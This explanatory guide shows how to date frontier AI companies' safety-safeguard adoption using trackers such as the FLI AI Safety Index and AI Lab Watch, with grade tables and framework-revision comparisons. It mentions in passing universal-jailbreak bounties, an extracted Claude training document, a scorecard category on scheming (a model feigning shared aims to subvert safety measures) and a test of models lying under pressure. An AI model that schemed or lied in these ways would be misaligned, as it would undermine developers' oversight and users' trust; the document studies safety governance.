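# Measuring Safeguard Adoption by Frontier AI Developers with External Trackers

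## What counts as adopting a safeguard

Several nonprofits, a university centre and at least one person working alone run trackers, which are public projects that record or score AI companies' safety practices against stated criteria. These practices, called safeguards, are meant to limit serious harm from the companies' models. Some are technical, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and some are organisational, such as a channel for whistleblowers. Most trackers concentrate on frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the most capable level of their time. Trackers rely heavily on self-disclosure, meaning information that companies provide about themselves. Much of this information is in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card, or model card,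 is the report a company publishes with a particular model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

Researchers can compare these records over several years to try to work out how a safeguard spread, including which developer had it first, when most developers had it, and who later dropped it. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as having a safeguard. That decision affects, for example, the date when it became usual for frontier developers to let outsiders test a new model before release.

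The date when frontier AI developers adopted external testing before release depends on what counts as adoption. If a promise is enough, July 2023 is defensible, because seven companies promised that month to test before release "in part by independent experts", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). If adoption requires evidence of testing at all the leading companies, it is defensible to say that it has not happened yet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, documents such testing at only four of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's model card did not specify any, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. A stricter standard might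 also require outsiders to check the company's own safety tests by verifying the results and judging the quality of the tests. The institute found no mention of such checks at any of the nine companies.

These answers do not disagree about the facts. They differ on whether a promise is enough, and on what the promise was about.

### Four stages, followed through one safeguard

It helps to record which stage a safeguard has reached instead of whether a company has adopted it. A safeguard can be announced, specified, reported in use or externally checked, and each stage has its own date. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report faults in its system, is a good example because it is one of the simplest safeguards.

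At the announced stage, a company has said it will do something. In July 2023, seven companies committed to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities", which could mean a bounty or just an email address. Ten months later, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a larger group promised to "incentivize" such reports. That comes closer to offering payment, but it doesn't specify who may take part, what counts as a fault or how much the company will pay.

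A safeguard is specified when the company gives enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it kept its word. OpenAI's bounty for its GPT-5.5 model is a clear example. According to the Future of Life Institute, the programme ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026, covered biological risks, and was open to people by invitation or application. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single method of getting round the model's safeguards that works on all kinds of questions) to clear all five of its test questions, with smaller discretionary rewards for partial success.

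A safeguard counts as "reported in use" when the company says it has put the safeguard into practice, preferably with details. Anthropic reports ongoing private bounties through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers, and offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The maximum reward is weak evidence of use because a company can offer $35,000 and never pay it. In the institute's bounty entries, the only figures on actual payouts are for xAI, whose programme explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. The best evidence of use is therefore for a conventional software-security bounty, which is a different safeguard.

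Companies vary widely in how much they disclose at this stage. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post on protections against biological misuse, compares four developers that all say they have such safeguards. In its author's view, OpenAI and especially Anthropic published a reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information on the subject.

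A safeguard counts as externally checked only if someone outside the company has confirmed it. For a bounty, that would mean confirming that the company received reports, paid for them and fixed the faults. Confidentiality terms make this hard. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that lets them reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The institute concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a good entry in its index is not enough for a safeguard to count as externally checked.

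The stages do not have to happen in order. A company may use outside testers for years before it writes them into a policy. The stages are not permanent either. According to its published dates, OpenAI's bounty closed on 22 June 2026, after the institute's evidence cut-off (the last day on which information counted towards the edition) but before the edition came out in July. A reader of the new index that month could therefore have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was still running this bounty, even though the institute had made no error.

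Companies also retreat from safeguards that had no end date. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A timeline that records only first appearances would keep listing all four as adopters of the pause pledge.

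### Fixing the safeguard before dating it

Measuring adoption requires a definition of the safeguard narrow enough that a company can fail to meet it. Five of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 edition run some kind of bounty. If the bounty has to cover how the model behaves, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify and xAI does not. Meta's status is unclear because the edition's summary credits it with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", while the detailed grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from the model. A researcher who used only the summary would record an adoption date for the wrong kind of bounty.

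"Before release" has the same weakness, because it can mean before public release or before wide deployment inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their safety tests after it had deployed the model widely to its own staff, while the outside tests at Meta finished before wide internal deployment. Both companies tested before public release, but someone worried about what a model might do inside the company would count only Meta as having adopted the safeguard.

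Even with a good definition, the records seldom show the exact day a company adopted a safeguard. They usually give an adoption interval, which is the period between the last evidence that a practice was absent and the first evidence that it was present. If one edition of a tracker establishes that a company had no bounty and the next edition finds one, the company started its bounty between those two findings, regardless of when the editions were published. The start of the interval requires evidence of absence, such as Z.ai's statement that it had commissioned no outside testing. A company's silence, like DeepSeek's, is not enough.

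### The commitments of 2023 to 2025

Timelines of this kind often include 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were only announcements. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that the testing pledge specified no common tests or benchmarks, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

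The first safety framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed in September 2023. The research nonprofit METR lists its successive versions, which had reached 3.4 by 2026. In late October 2023, the UK government set out 42 recommended practices, and six leading companies released safety policies on the same day at its request. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the recommended practices and found that the companies fell short. This was an early version of the comparison that trackers now make routinely.

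On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also affirmed external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, as current best practice, but they agreed to consider independent evaluators' results in their risk assessments only "as appropriate".

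The deadline fell on 10 February 2025, at the Paris summit. Three days earlier, the UK government had added more organisations to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promises.

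### Who keeps the records

Six trackers supply most of the material for a timeline:

- The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies across a broad set of practices, and has appeared in four editions since November 2024.
- SaferAI, a governance and research nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish.
- AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as a collection of information on what AI developers should do and are doing.
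- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford research centre, has measured since October 2023 how open developers are about their models.
- METR's list of frameworks collects the published policies and, for some companies, their dated versions.
- The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the sixteen original signatories on whether they did what they agreed to do in Seoul.

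The trackers are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators (the individual items a tracker scores) and underlying evidence for one part of its index, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for another, although its own reviewers do the grading. When two trackers agree, their scores may rest on the same evidence.

### First adopter, majority, whole industry

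For a given safeguard and stage, the industry's adoption date can be defined in at least three ways. The date the first developer adopted the safeguard shows that adoption was possible. The date most developers had adopted it is usually what people mean by "normal practice". The date all developers had adopted it comes last, if at all.

Safety frameworks show how far apart first, majority and universal adoption can be. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve were among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so a majority of signatories had a framework. Of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, five have one and four do not. Adoption is not yet universal even among the signatories, since METR's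 *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, with documents of a different kind. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the twenty signatories, so even if every signatory had a framework, that would not cover two of the nine companies in the index.

The choice of companies needs as much care as the choice of safeguard. When four companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, the share of signatories with a framework could change even if none of the original sixteen adopted or dropped one. The safest approach is to fix the list of companies at the start and report later additions separately.

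Which date matters depends on who is asking. A regulator may want to know whether it can now expect a safeguard of everyone. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has an established way of deciding this in industries such as chemicals. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* defines "good practice" as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Inspectors can look for good practice in official guidance, recognised standards and industry practice, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* makes it the minimum for compliance. An AI regulator that reasoned the same way would care most about the majority date, and would want it for safeguards in use, because safeguards that most developers have only promised are not yet industry practice.

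Courts may need to know when the first developer adopted a safeguard, not just when most had. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of frontier AI, explains that the duty of care in US tort law depends heavily on industry standards and established practices. Following common practice may therefore help a developer's defence, but it is not a complete defence. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the tugboat operators who came under a duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of custom in their trade. By that reasoning, a single early adopter can matter more than a majority, because it shows that the safeguard was available to other developers.

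Legislators draw on the same history when drafting laws, and those laws change what later adoption dates mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation now treats such frameworks as a point of reference. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that publishes one after such a law applies to it may only be complying, so its adoption date is much weaker evidence of what the industry regards as good practice than the date of a company that chose to publish in 2023.

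### The order of work

Building a timeline starts with writing down which safeguard, which companies and which stage of adoption it will cover. The trackers are worth consulting only after that, and a researcher needs to check what each tracker's indicators measure before interpreting its scores. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch cover many practices, while SaferAI's ratings concern the text of published frameworks.

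The researcher next has to consult the companies' own documents and date each announcement, change and withdrawal. Gaps will remain, and the researcher has to decide what a company's silence is evidence of. Comparisons between editions and between trackers should wait until then, because a score can change when the criteria change. The researcher then has to check whether a company ever used the safeguard it announced, which is the hardest step. Outside testing before release is a good test case for this procedure because the evidence is fairly rich by the standards of the field, but still supports answers as far apart as July 2023 and "not yet" on when the safeguard was adopted.

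## Reading the FLI AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch

The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both reduce a wide range of practices to one score per company. The scores get most of the attention, but the short entries beneath them are more useful for a timeline because they record what each company had published or done by a certain date. Knowing how the scores are produced still helps, because people quote them and a change of grade can look like news when very little has happened.

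### How the index is made

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used 37 indicators. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and scrutiny by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on four sets of safety benchmarks, plus watermarking, user privacy, incidents, military use and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can strip out a model's safety behaviour.
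- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the content of the frameworks that companies publish.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans, research and internal controls for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and, in three of its four indicators, whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10) covers the publication of technical details, voluntary codes, incident reports and the company's stance on regulation.

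These domains cover different stages of adoption. A company can earn credit in Information Sharing for signing a pledge, in Safety Frameworks for writing a policy, and in Risk Assessment only for tests it has carried out. The overall score averages the domains, so it does not measure how many safeguards a company has in use.

FLI chose the nine companies partly from Arena's model leaderboard as of 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for "one additional iteration". Anyone who uses the index to track DeepSeek may therefore need another source after that.

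To gather evidence, FLI's staff read system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports, preferring the companies' own documents where they could get them. They also emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey on 20 April, and five answered. The evidence cut-off was 3 June 2026, and FLI sent the reviewers its grading sheets the same day. For each indicator, the sheets define what counts, explain why it matters and give the facts for each company. Many also quote relevant laws and codes, and each domain has notes on Chinese regulation.

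The cut-off can make a safeguard appear to have been adopted one edition later than it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that scoring ended in early July, too soon to reflect OpenAI's commitment to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The next edition appeared in December, so a researcher who dated the commitment by the first edition that could include it would be about five months late.

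Seven outside specialists in AI research and governance graded the companies. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain, and graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Axios reported that the reviewers assigned grades "across 37 indicators", which could be wrongly read to mean that each company received 37 grades. The grading scales set absolute standards, so companies did not compete for a limited number of good grades. FLI fixed no weights within a domain, so reviewers could give most weight to whatever they thought most important. FLI then averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

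### The Summer 2026 grades

Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
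| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letters follow the US grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Each value is the minimum score for its grade, so a C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D-. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade instead, all three companies would be one grade step higher.

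The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, a C+, in the Winter 2025 edition. OpenAI then lost 0.03 points and dropped a grade. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. The results table shows a downward arrow only for OpenAI.

One reviewer can cause a fall of about 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers a company's grade from B to C, the domain score falls by 0.2 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.033. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, so OpenAI's grade could have changed even if the company had done nothing differently.

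A company can receive an F in a domain even if some reviewers graded it higher. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so its six domain scores must add up to about 2. Its one D- accounts for slightly less than 1 at most, so the other five domains, all graded F, must add up to about 1. At least one reviewer therefore gave Mistral better than an F in one of those five domains.

The overall score can also depend heavily on things other than safeguards. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got their best grade, a C-, in Current Harms, which accounts for about a third of each company's total. Reviewers credited Alibaba in particular with strong benchmark results. Meta got only a D- in the same domain, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. These facts about how models and products behaved are important, but they don't show which safeguards a company adopted or when.

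### What the grading sheets can date

The grading sheets contain much more information than the grades, as shown by their entries on behaviour specifications, which are documents that set out how a company wants its models to act. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, on 8 May 2024 and released five further versions by 18 December 2025, the last of which added principles for users under 18. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. Meta had no detailed specification by the cut-off but had promised one in the second version of its safety framework. FLI found none at the other six companies.

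These entries give a small timeline in which Anthropic was first, OpenAI followed a year later, and Meta had reached only the announced stage by June 2026. The entries for the other six companies are also useful because the indicator tracks publication. A competent search should find a detailed specification if a company has published one, so "none available" is fairly good evidence that none was public on 3 June. The same entry would be much weaker evidence about something companies do in private.

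However, a company can use guidance well before publishing it. The same sheet records that in 2025 an outsider extracted a document on Claude's character and values, about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, from the Claude 4.5 Opus model. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and that it had used it in training, so the company was training a model on detailed guidance before it published the new constitution. Researchers therefore can't rely on the publication date to tell when Anthropic first used such guidance.

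Other entries give less information. The sheet on the EU code of practice lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as "Signed", and notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of these entries has a date, so on their own they show only that the companies had signed by 3 June 2026. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared such information, but didn't say which ones. The report is evidence that the agreement was in use, but it doesn't establish when any particular company adopted it.

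A domain grade is even weaker evidence that a company has adopted a safeguard. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- in Safety Frameworks, a passing grade, though neither has published a safety framework. Reviewers raised their grades a little because they had dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, one step higher.

A change in a domain grade does not show which practice changed. Information Sharing has ten indicators, and a company could raise its grade by publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), reporting incidents or becoming more supportive of legislation. The grade could also rise because reviewers gave more weight to something the company was already doing. A changed grade is a reason to compare the two editions' grading sheets, but the date of any change in practice has to come from those sheets or the documents behind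 them.

### Checking the summary against the tables

Readers can also use the grading sheets and tables to check the report's prose. Under its key findings, the Future of Life Institute wrote that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, while its table has no grade above a D+ in that domain. The sentence is true, but most readers would take it to mean that at least one company got a C-. The institute repeated the sentence on its web page, so its appearance in both places isn't independent confirmation.

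The results chapter gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C+, but the table beside it and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary both give it a C. The C+ may be left over from the previous edition, when OpenAI did have that grade. Rounding can't explain it, because the same sentence also gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+, which rounding would have made a B-. The report also refers to "eight companies" but lists nine.

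A more consequential mismatch concerns human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. According to the report's discussion of Risk Assessment, no company conducted such trials for the flagship models in the index. Yet the grading sheet for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories. These statements could both be right, because FLI took some of the Gemini evidence from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and the trial may have used that model. But a researcher who relied only on the Risk Assessment discussion would record that Google DeepMind had no uplift trial for any model.

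Even the grading sheets need checking. The list of OpenAI's reports on malicious use gives almost the same title, about a covert Iranian influence operation, for both May and August 2024, and one of those entries is probably a mistake. The sheet on dangerous capabilities covers DeepSeek V4, while the sheet on behaviour specifications covers V3.2, so "DeepSeek in Summer 2026" refers to more than one model. The sheets usually link to their sources, which are more reliable for any date that matters.

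### Objections to the grading

The most obvious objection to the AI Safety Index is that reviewers choose their own weights. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Two reviewers could read this evidence and give very different grades, depending on whether they cared more about the policy or the company's conduct. FLI allows this discretion so that experts can emphasise what they judge most critical, but it acknowledges "an inherent tension" between that freedom and consistency across reviewers and domains.

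FLI's case for reviewer discretion is reasonable if the aim is to judge companies at one moment. Choosing fixed weights also takes judgement, and a rigid formula could give a company most of the marks for a whistleblowing policy that it undermines in practice. Discretion is a bigger problem for measuring change, because a grade can change when either the company's conduct or the reviewers' priorities change, and readers can't tell which from the grade alone.

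FLI does not publish individual grades, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. The method section also doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. Keeping grades confidential may well make reviewers more candid, and FLI does print unattributed remarks from them, some of which reveal disagreement. For example, some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone, which would help readers judge small changes.

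A more awkward objection concerns two Information Sharing indicators tied to FLI's own work. One gives companies credit for answering FLI's survey. The other concerns endorsement of an October 2025 statement, promoted by FLI, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. FLI defends the survey indicator by saying that the answers supplement public information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, called companies' participation "a win for transparency". The case for the second indicator is that an endorsement publicly commits people to restraint, especially when it comes from a company's leaders.

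The survey indicator is easier to defend because the answers contain information that was not previously public. The endorsement indicator measures agreement with a policy position. Someone who opposes a prohibition could accept every other indicator in the domain and still reject this one. Neither indicator is a safeguard as defined here, so a timeline of safeguards should leave both out.

If a reviewer weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, each would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall score, and going from an F to an A on one of them would add 4/60, or about 0.07. On those assumptions, xAI could have risen to a D- by answering the survey, and an endorsement from OpenAI's leadership could have restored the company's C+. A distortion of that size would not move a company from the bottom group to the top.

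The grades suggest that the effect was modest. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, unlike the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both companies got a D in Information Sharing. Alibaba may have scored better on other indicators, but Z.ai's cooperation with FLI did not visibly raise its grade.

### How AI Lab Watch works

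AI Lab Watch has the opposite design, with published weights and a single judge. According to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman launched it on 30 April 2024 without funding or affiliation to any organisation. He had hoped to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that he was not on course to do so. He explained in the post's comments that he went ahead largely to get feedback and decide whether to continue.

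A year later, Stein-Perlman (2025) replaced the scorecard, announcing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content "from scratch". The new version starts from actions he thinks companies should take, mostly to prevent extreme risks, and collects public information on whether they are taking them. The actions form criteria in seven categories, and both criteria and categories carry weights. The weights reflect how much an item matters for safety at present and how much the criteria can reveal about it.

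An archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025), current to 13 July 2025, has these scores in per cent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
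| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

"Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims and subverts safety measures to gain power. The percentages are low partly because the site's standards are so high. In the security category, for example, companies should be preparing to protect their models even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, so OpenAI's 0% doesn't mean it has no security.

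More than three quarters of Anthropic's leading score comes from two categories, which a reader can check because the weights are public. Its risk assessment score of 44, weighted at 27%, contributes 11.9 points, and its research score of 68, weighted at 14%, contributes 9.5. The other five categories add about 6, for a total of 27.5, which the site shows as 27.

Readers can also change AI Lab Watch's weights. For example, someone tracking safeguards may want to exclude the safety research that a company publishes or supports. Without that category, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Anthropic falls to about 21%, DeepMind to 15% and OpenAI to 14%. Meta drops from 5% to below 1% and ranks behind xAI, because nearly all its points came from research. Readers can't reweight the indicators within a domain of the AI Safety Index, because FLI's reviewers didn't grade them separately.

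### The dispute over the percentages

When Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls and said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's announcement, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site had so many numbers if its author was unhappy with them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, better than any existing substitute, and conveyed real information that a more cautious presentation would lose. A commenter who had helped to design the site added that readers can use the numbers to see where to look, such as a category in which companies differ widely. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to score companies on guesswork, and asked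 what 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

Nobody in the thread answered Lindström, but the site's structure provides part of an answer. A score of 100% would mean that a company was doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction. The list is not exhaustive, so even that score would not make a company safe, and 37% does not correspond to any particular level of risk. Readers can learn something from a gap as large as 68% against 0% on research, but probably not from a gap of two or three points between companies near the bottom.

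Security is hard to score from public information. After the 2024 launch, a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic and much more experience protecting its assets. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said it was hard to capture how good a company's security is with objective criteria based on public information. His security scores therefore depend on how much a company reveals as well as on how well it protects its models. More reviewers would not have solved that problem. FLI has seven, and it doesn't try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

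### Using a tracker that has stopped

Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the site can't support any claims about what companies do now. Its 0% score for Meta on misuse prevention, for example, is one person's assessment from 2025, made before Meta released its Muse Spark model.

Old assessments are still good evidence about the period they date from. In one respect they are better than a current page, because nobody has revised them in light of later events. The July 2025 copy is dated and preserves the scores for seven companies, including Microsoft, which is not among the nine in FLI's latest edition. The detailed entries behind each score are more useful than the percentages, for the reason Stein-Perlman gave. Researchers should save a copy of any entry they use, since an unmaintained site can disappear.

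The material around the scorecard may stay useful longer than the scores. *AI companies commitments* announced a separate page that lists what companies have promised. The page doesn't feed into the scorecard, so doubts about the weights don't affect it. It can also help date the announced stage for promises made before the updates stopped.

Readers can use Stein-Perlman's blog posts to date changes that no score captures. On 27 August 2025, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he wrote that until three months earlier AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By the time of the post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, which meant that safety depended on their safeguards. That puts the change at those four companies between roughly late May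 and late August 2025.

Meta was not on his list. But in FLI's grading sheets for Summer 2026, Meta's own report on Muse Spark rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Together, the two trackers suggest that Meta began making this kind of claim between 27 August 2025 and 3 June 2026. The publication date of Meta's report would narrow the interval.

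## Dating when a safeguard was announced, changed or withdrawn

Trackers can usually date a change in a company's practice to within several months, and the company's own documents can often narrow this to a day. Doing so mainly involves finding the earliest document that describes the safeguard, checking that the previous version does not, and keeping copies of both. Without such a pair, the timeline should give an adoption interval instead of a date.

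### Finding and keeping the documents

METR's list of safety frameworks is a good place to start because it links to the policies themselves. It gives the month of every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is precise enough for most purposes, but versions 3.1 and 3.2 both appear under April 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives their effective dates as 2 April and 29 April respectively.

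A single policy can have more than one date. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on how staff can report breaches of its framework, but it had already released the policy internally in February. A timeline of public disclosure should use the March date, and a timeline of safeguards in use should use the February one. Each entry therefore needs a label for the type of date used.

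News reports can help when a document's own date is missing or doubtful. Fortune (2025) reported on 16 April 2025 that OpenAI had updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the previous day, 15 April.

Researchers should save every version they find, because a company can replace a file without telling anyone. xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its Risk Management Framework 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline. Under that draft, Grok models could answer certain dangerous requests only from vetted, highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors. Ten days later, xAI (2025) issued another draft with the same title, which it still called the first. Under this one, Grok could also answer if the information was "already readily and easily available", for example through an internet search.

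Neither draft has a change log. Someone who had saved only the later draft would conclude that the exception had been there from the start. Comparing the two drafts places its addition between 11 and 20 February 2025. A copy in a public archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is better than a private one because other people can check it.

Even an official change log may omit important details. The UK government's log entry for the companies that joined the Seoul list in February 2025 doesn't include their names, so the names came from MLex. Comparing archived copies of the list from before and after the change would also have identified the companies.

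### Comparing versions

Software can find every word that a company added or deleted, but a person has to decide which changes matter. It is worth looking first at numbers, at which models and users a rule covers, and at verbs such as "will", "would" and "may". The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 differs from the February drafts in all these ways:

| Subject | February 2025 drafts | August 2025 framework |
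|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Example limits on scores in six benchmarks | Several of the same benchmarks, with no limits on scores |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit on answers | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 |
| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% on a test called MASK | Must lie less than half the time on MASK |
| Imminent catastrophe | Would immediately notify law enforcement | May notify law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |
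| Theft of a model by a non-state group | Intends to have adequate security | Reports that it has adequate security |

Recording this revision simply as stronger or weaker would be misleading. xAI turned one example limit into a rule, added another rule and reported that it had put its security standard into practice. But it also dropped the capability limits and gave itself more discretion in an emergency.

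The capability limits had never moved past the announced stage. In the February drafts, xAI wrote each limit as an unknown percentage with an example in brackets, such as 15% on a test of practical virology, and planned to set the real figures later. Comparison scores in the drafts showed that existing AI models had already exceeded the example limits on four of the six benchmarks. On one multiple-choice biology test, the example limit was 65% and GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. A model that capable could have stayed under the limit only if its safeguards lowered its score.

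xAI may therefore have concluded that it made more sense to limit what a model will answer than what it knows. But this also means that the August thresholds put no limit on how capable a model can become in biology or hacking. xAI set out the new thresholds without explaining why it had dropped the old ones. Elsewhere in the framework it wrote only that it might change its approach in order to improve it.

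A tracker can miss a change like this. In December 2025, METR still counted xAI among nine companies with capability thresholds, citing a sentence in which xAI mentions "quantitative thresholds" in general. But the quantitative thresholds in xAI's framework concerned the model's answers and honesty.

xAI has revised the framework at least twice since. xAI (2025) dated one version 31 December 2025 and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In that version, xAI listed best practices from the Frontier Model Forum among the standards it refers to. xAI (2026) left the forum out of the same sentence in a version dated 30 June 2026. This may be a small edit or a sign that xAI no longer follows those practices, and comparing the texts can't settle which.

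### When only an interval is possible

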